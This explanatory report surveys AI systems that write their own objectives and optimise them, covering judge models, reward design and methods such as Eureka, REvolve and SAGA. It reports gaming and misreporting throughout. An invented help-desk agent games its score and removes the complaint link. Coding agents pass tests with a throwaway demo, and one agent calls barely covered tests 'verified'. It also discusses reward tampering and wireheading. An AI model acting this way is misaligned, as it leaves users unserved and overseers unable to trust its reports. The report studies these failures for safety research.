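# Objectives Written by AI Systems: The Risk of Optimising a Self-Chosen Score

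## Goals, proxies and search: the background

Many AI systems get their results by search: they generate candidate answers, score each one, keep those that score highest and often start again from those. For a long time people wrote the scoring rule, but increasingly an AI system writes it. Someone states a goal in ordinary words, the system turns it into a function that returns a number, and the same system then searches for whatever makes that number as large as possible. Such a function is, roughly, a self-chosen objective. The danger is that the number can go up while what people wanted gets no better, or gets worse.

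The *true goal* is what the people who set the task want, even if no one can write it down or measure it. A *proxy objective* is a computable score that a system uses in place of the true goal. Researchers call it a fitness function in evolutionary search and a reward function in reinforcement learning. The *evaluator* is whatever computes the score during the search, such as a few lines of code, a suite of tests or another model. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025) makes much the same distinction between a goal, which is the user's intention, and an objective, which is the system's working version of it.

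*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the true goal is difficult to optimise directly because human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because properties such as truthfulness are hard to define simply. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) goes further and calls the true reward an idealisation. In practice, researchers estimate it with expert review or with tests written independently of the score. So whenever an experiment shows a score rising while the true goal suffers, the evidence about the true goal comes from another measurement, which has faults of its own.

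### The help desk

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to "make the help desk better". (The company and its figures are invented.) The agent needs something it can compute, so it writes

score = tickets closed per hour − complaints per hour

and sets about raising it. It soon finds that a stock reply with a link to the manual lets it close a ticket at once. Customers whose problem persists write in again, which opens a new ticket, which the agent closes in the same way. Later it drops the complaint link from its closing e-mail.

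| Per hour | At the start | With stock replies | Complaint link gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| Complaints | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Score** | **9** | **20** | **24** |
| Problems solved | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The score more than doubles while a third fewer customers get help. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy objective without the corresponding gain in the true goal, and the agent has done it in two ways here. It used stock replies to exploit the formula's failure to measure whether customers' problems were solved, and it spoiled the measurement itself by dropping the link. Neither required a bug or ill will, and a human manager might well have written the same formula. The formula also lets one extra closed ticket make up for one extra complaint, a trade-off that nobody consciously chose.

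### Why a search needs a number

A search may compare thousands of candidates, too many for a person to judge each one. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google DeepMind that searches for better programs. According to Google Cloud's documentation page *Quantify the optimization target*, AlphaEvolve cannot search on a problem if a person has to judge the quality of solutions by hand. The software maximises a single number, which must rise whenever the solution really improves and must always be the same for the same candidate. If no such number exists, the user must first build a stand-in.

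The guide gives methods for doing this. For a matter of taste, an expert repeatedly picks the better of two outputs. The user then fits a statistical model to those choices and uses the model to score outputs. For a goal with several parts, the user takes a weighted sum of the parts, such as w₁A − w₂L − w₃M. The help-desk score has this form, with two terms and both weights set to one.

Searches also work better with finely graded scores than with pass or fail, because a pass-or-fail score leaves most candidates tied and gives the search no direction. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* illustrates the remedy, and its hazard, with a program that plays matches in a tournament. Counting wins alone is too coarse, so the guide suggests

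score = matches won + w × (points scored ÷ points possible), with w below 1.

The fraction never exceeds 1, so when w is below 1, any share of the points is worth less than one more win, and points only break ties. If w is 5, a program that wins no matches but takes 45% of the points scores 2.25, while one that wins a match with 10% of the points scores 1.5. The search would then favour programs that collect points and lose, so the extra term that made the score easier to climb has also added a new way for the score to diverge from the goal.

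### Three kinds of search

The simplest kind is *best-of-n selection*. A model writes n answers to the same prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The model itself does not change. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each answer, often use related techniques. The number n is a convenient measure of *optimisation pressure*, or how strongly the search selects for a high score. A statistical review with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that a larger n raises the chance of finding a strong answer and also the chance of finding one that exploits the evaluator's mistakes. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of containing a particular exploit, the chance that at least one of a thousand answers contains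 it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The user then receives an answer with the exploit if the evaluator rates it above all the others.

*Evolutionary search* with a language model builds on hill-climbing. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain it with the problem of drawing as many edges as possible between 50 points without forming a triangle or a cycle of length four. A hill-climber starts from a random graph, adds or removes an edge, keeps the change if the score improves, and stops when no such change helps. AlphaEvolve does something similar with a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an evaluator runs and scores each new version. The highest scorers become the parents of the next generation. In the mode the group used most, each program is itself a search procedure with a fixed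 time budget, such as 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials.

The results therefore depend heavily on the evaluator. Georgiev and his co-authors describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploits flaws in the evaluator instead of finding a genuine solution. For instance, when an evaluator checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points, the system could exploit the gaps between them. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a later study by Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a mathematician watched AlphaEvolve define a new type of list for which "length" meant something else. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but it was able to cheat here without doing so.

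In *reinforcement learning*, the search adjusts a *policy*, the rule a system uses to pick its next action. The system acts, the evaluator returns a reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The result can depend heavily on the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot that had to press a button. The researchers trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded.

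For language models, the reward can come from a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, from an AI judge, or from a program such as a set of unit tests. Wang and colleagues treat all of these as lossy proxies. Even unit tests, which look objective, check only the final answer and not how the model reached it. Unlike best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning stores exploits of the reward in the model's parameters. This matters for safety because the model carries them into later use.

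### Judge models

A *judge model* is a language model that evaluates an output against a set of criteria, often a rubric, and returns a score or verdict. Developers use judges when no formula can measure what they care about, such as whether a reply to a customer was clear and polite. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, and that in an influential early study strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. The paper also lists known weaknesses, including that judges recognise and favour their own writing.

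Commercial agents already work this way. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a feature in which the user supplies a rubric, an agent produces the work, and a separate grader assesses it against each criterion. The grader returns its findings so that the agent can try again, for three rounds by default and twenty at most. The grader has its own context window, so the agent's reasoning cannot influence it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the feature raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop.

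How far to trust such a verdict depends a good deal on the question. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of 2,391 paired answers that human experts had compared. Leaving out pairs the experts had called ties, the judges agreed with them 79% to 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges scored only 0.38 to 0.51 on this measure. On JudgeBench, where the items have objectively correct answers, scores ranged far more widely, from 0.27 to 0.88, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Some judges also favoured answers in a particular position, though the best hardly did so, and the familiar preference for longer answers had nearly vanished.

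These figures describe a judge's record on ordinary answers, but a search selects the answers the judge scores highest, which will tend to include any that it overrates. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, was unchanged. Google Cloud advises against using a raw rubric judge as the live score for AlphaEvolve, calling it "slow, noisy, and quick to reward-hack".

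### Why AI systems now write their own objectives

Many goals have no ready-made metric. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, observe that a research project may begin with a goal such as "develop an efficient algorithm", and that it usually has several criteria for success, which shift as understanding grows. They therefore had a language-model agent write 42 scoring functions during the search to rank 414 designs for a solver of logic problems. They do not trust any one function, because one that rewards good performance on small problems, for example, may favour solvers that do badly on large ones.

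Writing the metric by hand is slow, and the result is often wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected other researchers' accounts of how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight teams that described their process had written down a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had already concluded from this kind of difficulty that a reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants, and should be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

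Language models write rewards faster than people do. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, their rewards also typically far surpass human-written ones by the usual measure, but that measure is itself a proxy. One policy produced by such a process controlled a simulated care robot and scored well on the benchmark for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

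Convenience is another reason to let AI systems write their own objectives. With *CVEvolve* (2026), a system for discovering data-processing algorithms, scientists describe their metric in words and the agent writes the code that computes it. AlphaEvolve now has an assistant that drafts the evaluation function from a description of the problem. Mathematicians who rarely write code liked it very much, though Bäuerle and colleagues found in internal tests that both the users' descriptions and the generated set-ups were sometimes wrong at first. In April 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained a command called /goal, which keeps the agent looping until it evaluates the goal as complete or its budget runs out (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). OpenAI's *Prompting* suggests that users who find their goal hard to define ask Codex to interview them and draft one with clear success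 criteria.

In July 2026, Ju, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, asked Codex in a few lines to draft instructions for speeding up a program that finds all the points within a given distance of one another (Ju, 2026, *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*). The results had to match those of a brute-force search. Codex wrote the correctness tests and the rules for accepting a change, then optimised the program against them, as did Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after it. One of Claude Code's versions cut the running time from 360 to 260 milliseconds, but it had changed the order of some additions, and the rounding differences altered which points near the boundary counted as neighbours. Codex found the fault in a later audit, after the original tests had missed it, and the repair added less than 8 milliseconds to the running time.

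## What counts as an objective the AI chose for itself

Codex wrote its own tests, so it is unclear whether it was pursuing its own objective or Ju's. People also use phrases like "the AI sets its own goals" to mean several different things, so "self-chosen objective" needs an exact definition.

### The definition and four questions

A system receives a goal G in words. It produces a function f that gives every candidate x a number, and then it searches for

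x* = arg max f(x),

the candidate with the highest number. The candidates may be programs, molecules, replies to customers or settings of a neural network's parameters. The function f is an *AI-written objective* if an AI system composed its content. It is a *self-chosen objective* if the same system also searches for the x that maximises it and no person settled what f contains. Several models count as one system here if they pass work to one another with no person in between.

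The definition concerns who controls the objective, not how good it is, so the help-desk formula would be no better if a manager had written it. But the agent has only G and whatever context came with it, while a manager also knows, at least vaguely, what a well-run help desk looks like and may notice when the formula ranks a bad week above a good one.

Four questions place any particular case:

1. Who wrote f?
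2. Who may revise it once the search has begun?
3. Who computes it?
4. What outside the system can overrule it?

The answers often differ within a single case. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward from a rubric as

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y),

where y is a response to the prompt x, each cₖ is a criterion, s is the mark for that criterion and wₖ is its weight. A person might write the criteria while one model picks the weights and another gives the marks. Who gives the marks matters in its own right, because a model that grades itself can raise its score without changing its answer, an effect that Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, isolated by experiment.

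To overrule f, something outside the system must be able to reject a result that f rates highly, using information that does not come from f. A second opinion without such information helps little. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent repeatedly edited its own work and a judge model decided which edits to keep. When the requirements were visible in the work itself (an e-mail field, exactly three steps, 40 to 80 words of copy), the judge correctly rejected edits that only polished the wording. When the true measure was hidden, the same judge accepted 40% of the edits that made things worse. The agent's verdict on its own edits was uninformative in both settings.

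*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how outside information can help a population of agents recover from a wrong target. Agents generate variants of themselves and keep whichever one the evaluator rates closest to its target. If the target is wrong, the agents converge on the wrong behaviour, and generating more variants makes them converge faster. The population still recovers because reproduction depends on real outcomes instead of the evaluator's ratings, so a lineage that already behaves correctly leaves more offspring. Recovery is slowest when the wrong target is close to the right one, because the correct lineage then has only a small advantage. The model assumes that this lineage exists from the start, which a company with a single help-desk agent can't rely on.

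### A scale of delegation

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts reward functions by where they come from. Some are written by hand, some are learned from human demonstrations, goals or preferences, and some are generated by an AI. The AI-generated group is too broad for this report, so we split it into three by who can revise or overrule f.

| Arrangement | Who writes f | Who may revise it | What can overrule it |
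|---|---|---|---|
| Person-written | A person | People | People's own view of the results |
| Learned from judgements | A training algorithm, from people's judgements | People, by judging more cases | Fresh human judgements |
| AI-written, human-selected | An AI system | The AI system, by proposing new versions | A metric that people chose |
| AI-written, frozen | An AI system, once | No one during the search | Nothing during the search, though people may discard the result |
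| AI-written, self-revised | An AI system | The same system | Nothing |

Only the frozen and self-revised arrangements count as self-chosen objectives. The table omits what computes f because, in any row, it could be code, a judge model or the optimising system itself.

Human selection of AI-written objectives can be strict or loose. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model proposes criteria for good reasoning, but a criterion counts only if meeting it correlates with reaching the correct final answer. This test is strict, but it works only where correct answers are available. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a looser process for a racing game. A language model writes reward functions, and the software discards those that fit poorly with stored preferences and trains an agent on each of the rest. A vision-language model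 then compares the agents in pairs, and a person gives feedback on the best one. The stored preferences come from the vision-language model's comparisons, so the person influences the selection only through feedback on one agent per round.

Without such selection, an AI author may choose whatever is easy to count, such as tickets closed per hour. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when AI agents were asked to write evaluations for other agents without special guidance, they produced a dozen or more metrics each and favoured response times and token counts over whether the task succeeded.

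EvoLM, a training method from Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, comes close to the self-revised end. One model with 8 billion parameters plays two roles. It writes a rubric for each question and it also writes answers, which a smaller, frozen judge marks against the rubric. Training alternates between the roles every 50 steps. The reward for a rubric r on a question q is mostly the margin

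J(q, r, a⁺) − J(q, r, a⁻),

where J is the judge's mark, a⁺ is the answer presumed better and a⁻ the one presumed worse. No person labels these pairs. One of the three ways of forming them takes a recent answer as a⁺ and an answer from earlier in training as a⁻, on the assumption that the model has improved in between. If training had taken a wrong turn, that rule would reward rubrics for approving of it, and the judge could not object, because it only applies the rubric it receives.

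People still chose the prompts, the judge and the pairing rule, so even here the delegation is incomplete. The trained model averaged 69.3% across twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% when GPT-4.1, a stronger model from OpenAI, wrote the rubrics. These results show that the arrangement can work for 500 training steps, but the benchmark scores could not override a rubric during training.

Some systems fall between rows, and others can change position on the scale. *EvoRubric* (2026) lets a model add criteria while a base rubric, a verifier and a grader stay fixed. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a discovery system that lets scientists choose whether to help set new objectives, only comment on results, or leave both jobs to the AI.

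Delegating more to the AI does not necessarily worsen results. Zhang and colleagues compared several arrangements by a measure that people had chosen, the largest problem size at which a solver could finish more than half of 100 test problems within a fixed budget. Every run started from a solver that reached size 453. After 56 new designs, the search had reached 905 both with a frozen AI-written objective and with their evolving set of AI-written objectives. With a frozen objective from an expert, it reached 1,280 in one run and 640 in another. The runs are too few and their results too spread out to rank the arrangements, but they give no sign that an expert's formula is reliably better.

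### Learned goals that nobody wrote

A system can also acquire an objective that nobody wrote. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can happen in ordinary training, which searches for network parameters that do well on a *base objective*, such as a reward function. The resulting network may itself run a search, for instance by ranking possible plans. The criterion it uses in that search is its *mesa-objective*, which training selected because it produced good performance.

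Their example is an agent that learns to solve mazes in which every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door, so an agent that seeks red things earns as much as one that seeks doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent that seeks red things goes to the objects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a real experiment of this type, in which an agent was trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the usual place. It had not learned to seek the coin, but its behaviour alone does not prove that it ran an internal search, which a mesa-objective requires.

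A self-chosen objective, by contrast, exists as code or text that people can read. Hubinger and his co-authors call the match between the base objective and the programmers' intention *outer alignment*, and the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective *inner alignment*. In those terms, a bad self-chosen objective is a failure of outer alignment in which an AI wrote the objective. Both failures can also occur together. If the company trained a new model on the help-desk score, the model might learn to value short replies because they went with high scores in training. People could then no longer tell what the model was pursuing by reading the formula.

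### Curiosity, changed goals and tampering

Researchers sometimes reward an agent for curiosity, for example in proportion to how badly it predicted what it has just seen. Although they call these rewards intrinsic, people write the reward formula and the agent's predictions are only one of its inputs, so the rewards count as person-written. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) finds four recurring ingredients in this tradition: a model that predicts the environment, updates to that model from experience, a reward for the system's improvement, and actions chosen in view of that reward. None of these requires the agent to write the formula.

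*Autotelic* agents come closer to fitting the definition. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for agents that generate their own goals, where a goal is a pair of a compact description and a function that measures progress towards it. Such an agent may well write f, but G is missing. If a robot decides for itself to stack blocks and the tower is useless, it has not failed at anything it was asked to do. But if its owner asked it to learn skills for kitchen work and it invented goals to serve that request, those goals would fit the definition.

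Rewriting f also differs from changing what an agent ultimately pursues. Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent will protect its final goals because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalised the argument and found self-modification harmless exactly when the agent foresees its consequences and judges them by its current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) argues, however, that agents which optimise imperfectly can drift from their goals at an exponential rate. Even if Omohundro is right, his argument doesn't imply that an agent will protect f, which is only a means to G. An agent devoted to G would rewrite f whenever it found a better stand-in, and an agent with a mistaken idea of G would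 make f worse by rewriting it.

Interfering with the measurement is a separate case. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define *reward tampering* as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, through either the reward function or its input. They exclude gaming, in which an agent exploits a function it has left alone. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same distinction. An older name for such interference is *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. The help-desk agent was gaming its score when it sent stock replies, but it tampered with an input when it removed the complaint link.

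Writing the formula was neither, because the company had asked for one. The boundary is harder to see when an agent may also revise the formula. Suppose the agent deletes the complaints term halfway through. This is tampering if the company expected the formula to stay fixed. If the company had left the formula to the agent, the deletion is an ordinary revision that breaks no rule, though customers fare just as badly.

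### Hard cases

Some models train on their own majority answer. In the method of Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, a model answers each question 32 times, and every answer earns

r(y) = 1 if it matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers wrote this rule and the model cannot revise it, so the objective is not self-chosen. But the model's own attempts determine which answer is rewarded. If 20 of the 32 attempts give the same wrong number, that number earns the reward. As with a self-revised objective, the main weakness is that nothing outside the model checks whether the answer is correct. It "remains unsettled" when such training works.

 

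*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists collapse and the loss of correct answers among the known failures. People would have some power to overrule the vote if they used a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

An AI judge that follows principles written by people still chooses part of its objective, because a principle such as "be helpful" leaves it to decide what counts as help. Constitutional AI works roughly this way, training a model with one list of principles that applies to every prompt. In many newer methods, a model first turns general principles into a rubric for each prompt. Shan and Shao treat the principles and the rubric as the same kind of object. The principles give a probability distribution over criteria, P(R), before the prompt x is seen, and the rubric comes from P(R | x) afterwards. On this view, how much of the objective the AI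 wrote is a matter of degree. One rough way to gauge it is to give the same principles to two different judges. If they rank answers differently, the judges are supplying much of the content. Agreement is weaker evidence that the principles supply it, because both models may have the same tendencies.

When a coding agent writes its own tests, the share of tests passed is a self-chosen objective if the agent works until they all pass and then stops. The tests are just a tool if people run other tests before they accept the code. Those other tests often miss much of the changed code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests ran only 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. The agent's own assurance is a poor substitute. *SCATE* (2026) describes an agent that reported its tests as "generated and verified"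 when they exercised only 31% of the branches in the code.

An agent that reward hacks tests written by people is not optimising an objective it chose for itself. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked agents to write a software library and let them run the tests as they worked. The agents passed by writing the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, and left the library itself unused or missing. Ju's case is mixed, because Ju chose running time as the measure, while Codex wrote the conditions a faster version had to meet to count.

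Finally, suppose the help-desk agent shows its formula to a manager, who finds it reasonable and approves it without working out what it rewards. The content of f is still the agent's, and the manager would probably have approved a worse formula just as readily, so f remains a self-chosen objective. Lo and Zhao argue that oversight must include the ability to reject changes and redirect the system. The manager formally has both powers but sees a rising score and no complaints, and so has no reason to use either. The case would be different if the manager had taken a sample of old tickets, checked which customers actually got help, and made the agent propose formulas until one ranked the good weeks above the bad, because a human measure would then have selected the formula, even though the agent wrote it.

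## How AI systems write the functions they optimise

A manager might have an agent propose formulas until one ranks the good weeks above the bad. Robotics researchers have used this method on a larger scale since 2023. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots and used a measure written by people to choose among them. Later methods mostly keep this loop but choose among the functions differently.

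### Robot rewards

Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, minus any reward function the code contains. The code names the quantities that a reward can use, such as the position of each fingertip. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as short Python programs, the software trains a separate policy on each, and a fitness function F scores the trained policies. GPT-4 then sees the best reward function again, with a summary of how F and each term of the reward moved during training, and writes 16 new versions. A run lasts five rounds, and the researchers made five runs per task. The search is looking for

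R* = arg max F(A(R)),

where A(R) is the policy that training produces from the reward R. GPT-4 wrote R, but R survives only if its policy does well on F, which came with the benchmark. This is the AI-written, human-selected arrangement in a fairly strict form.

On 20 of the 29 tasks, F records only success or failure, so training directly on it would often fail. Eureka's rewards give more detailed feedback. They matched or beat expert researchers' rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Eureka selected each reward from up to 400 AI-written candidates by their scores on F, the same measure used for these results, while the experts supplied only one reward per task. However, the training settings favoured the experts, because they had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards. In a few cases the winning reward correlated negatively with the expert's,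 so an expert who read the formula might well have rejected it.

F can be wrong too, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. They trained a second simulated humanoid to run, using a person's written comments in place of the automatic summary, and showed 20 people videos of both runners. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, which ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

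In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that anyone who can write a good F could arguably have written a good reward, which they call a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". The objection is weak for a robot hand that has to open a door, because a program can easily check whether the door is open. The hard part is turning that check into a reward from which the robot can learn, and Eureka does this. The objection is strong for driving, because there is no such simple check for good driving.

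REvolve uses GPT-4 to write the rewards and people to judge the resulting behaviour. In each generation, ten volunteers each watch 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the better behaviour in each pair. The Elo system, which is used to rate chess players, turns their choices into a fitness score for each reward. The volunteers also tick boxes to say what was good or needs work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it changes one term of a reward or combines terms from two. Eureka keeps only the best reward of each round, whereas REvolve keeps any that reaches the average of its subpopulation, so that a mediocre reward with one good idea can still contribute.

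Fresh volunteers then judged the final policies. In driving, REvolve's policy scored 1575, Eureka's (also with human feedback) scored 1499, and the policy trained on an expert's reward function scored 1397. A human driver scored 1586. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer a policy over one rated d points lower with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)). They would therefore prefer REvolve's policy to the one trained on the expert's reward about 74% of the time, and the human driver to REvolve's policy about 52% of the time.

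For comparison, the group also wrote fitness functions by hand for all three of its tasks, including driving, which rather weakens the claim that writing them by hand is infeasible. A variant of REvolve that used these functions to select rewards still scored lower on them than the version guided by people. Each version was run only twice. People had supplied comments as well as votes, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

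### Models in place of the human judge

Volunteers are slow and expensive, so newer systems use models instead. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, whose vision-language model picks the best racing agent of each round, tests how much of this work models can do. The instruction was to win races within the rules and with good sportsmanship. In the main version, a member of the research team commented on each winner before the next round. In another, a language model wrote those comments, which made the objective self-revised. A third version kept the human comments but trained an agent on only one reward per round, with no selection.

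An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five agents trained on the reward used to train GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent.

| | Human comments, five rewards trained per round | Human comments, one reward per round | Model's comments, five rewards trained per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
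| Agents that placed better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The closed loop searched more than the one-reward version but did much worse. Its selector explains little of the gap, because the same vision-language model picked the winners in the main version. That model agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 79%. Unlike the main version, the closed loop had no person to notice that the best agent of the round was still bumping into other cars. One person gave all the comments, on one track with one car, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks.

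*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to detect when a reward has produced the wrong behaviour. For example, a robot dog told to trot might drag its hind legs and pull itself along with the front ones, earning a high reward for moving forward. After each training run, a video-language model describes how the robot's behaviour differs from the request. Three language-model roles (one that proposes a change, one that criticises it and one that decides) then choose an earlier reward to return to and a change to make. At the end, the software picks the policy whose description best matches the request. People supply the initial request, and after that *ROOT* is close to the self-revised end of the scale.

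The researchers tested the results with measures computed from the simulator's state, independently of the generated rewards. ROOT reached 86.8% on trotting, compared with 79.6% for Eureka. For a four-legged robot's sideways crab-crawl, the results conflicted. A video-language model rated ROOT's crawl at 4.44 out of 5 and that of Text2Reward, an older method, at 2.72, but by the simulator's record of foot contacts ROOT was only 48% accurate and Text2Reward 65%. Either measure could be wrong, since a person had to decide which foot contacts count as a crab-crawl. Human evaluators preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of pairwise comparisons, which at the lower end is hardly better than chance. Video models may rate the results of a search steered by such a model more highly than people do.

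All these methods need a lot of compute because each candidate reward requires its own training run. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises its reward search as a tree to reuse earlier attempts, lists this as its main limitation. The compute requirement also limits optimisation pressure, which lowers the chance of finding a reward that fools the selector.

People can also delegate other parts of the learning process to AI systems while keeping control of the final measure. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, applied REvolve's method to the learning rule, including the loss function that training minimises. They used each candidate rule to train agents in five standard environments, with five random seeds each, and averaged the normalised scores to get the rule's fitness. The models wrote whole algorithms,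 but this work belongs in the human-selected row of the scale because people had fixed the environments, their rewards and the method of averaging scores.

### Yes-or-no requirements

Robot behaviour at least leaves a record that a simulator can measure. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, tackled tasks without any programmed fitness function. Their system, MADE, first has a language model split an instruction into requirements that a judge can answer with yes or no. "Is this chart good?" becomes "Is the chart a scatter plot?", "Does the title exist?" and so on. A second model writes four candidate solutions. A judge model marks each requirement as met (1) or unmet (0), and the fitness of a candidate is the share it meets:

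g(v) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) ÷ k.

The better half of the candidates become parents, and the creator model uses the judge's written criticism to decide what to change in their offspring. The search stops after three rounds, or sooner if a candidate meets every requirement. On the scale of delegation, the objective is AI-written and frozen, with a judge model as its evaluator. The models do not change, unlike self-rewarding language models, which train on their own verdicts.

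| Benchmark | Comparison system | MADE | Scorer named in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI (software), requirements met | 39.9% | 61.9% | None |
| InfoBench (hard instructions), all constraints met | 72% | 95% | None |
| BigGen (reasoning and other skills), 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 | The judge |
| MatPlotBench (charts), 0 to 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 | The judge |

The BigGen and MatPlotBench scores came from the judge agent, the same role that steered the search. After evolution, the BigGen average for multilingual tasks was 4.99 out of 5. The answers may have been close to perfect, or the creator may have learned within three rounds what this judge scores highly, and a score from the same judge can't distinguish the two. Removing the judge's written criticism lowered the chart score from 59.9 to 54.3. This drop is also ambiguous, because the criticism could have improved the charts or taught the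 creator what the judge scores highly.

Zhao and colleagues found that the judge's repeated ratings of the same charts agreed closely even when they added noise to the images, with an intraclass correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean perfect agreement). This consistency doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because a judge could overlook the same missing axis label every time.

The paper leads with its software result, in which MADE beat GPT-Pilot, the best of three other coding agents, by 22 points. GPT-Pilot met 39.9% of the requirements. MADE's first batch of candidates, before any evolution, already met 48.5%, so the three rounds of search account for about 13 of the 22 points. Over those rounds, the share of tasks that MADE solved completely fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, while GPT-Pilot solved 5.5%. DevAI has 55 tasks, so these shares are two tasks, one task and three tasks, too few to prove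 that the search did harm. Still, the formula permits such a fall, because the last missing requirement counts no more in g than the first, whereas to someone who wants a working program it may be worth more than all the others together.

### SAGA: objectives that grow during the search

MADE settles its requirements at the start. SAGA, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, changes its objectives as it goes, somewhat like the agent that wrote 42 scoring functions for a solver of logic problems, and for much the same reason. It has four modules:

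1. The *planner* reads the goal, any background that people have supplied and a report on the previous round. It proposes objectives, each with a description, a direction (maximise or minimise) and sometimes a weight.
2. The *implementer* turns each objective into code. It reuses an existing scoring function if one fits, and otherwise searches the web for a method, writes a program and tests it. If it finds no reliable way to compute an objective, it sends the objective back to the planner.
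3. The *optimiser* searches for candidates that score well on the current objectives. It can be an evolutionary search, a reinforcement-learning agent or something else.
4. The *analyser* examines the scores and the candidates, with code of its own if need be, and writes the report for the next round. It can also end the search.

The three levels of human involvement are co-pilot, semi-pilot and autopilot. In co-pilot mode, scientists may edit both the planner's objectives and the analyser's report. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the report. Co-pilot objectives count as AI-written and human-selected, though scientists select them by judgement rather than by a fixed measure. Autopilot objectives count as self-revised, but people still write the goal and the background, and in the antibiotic work they also supplied the starting objectives.

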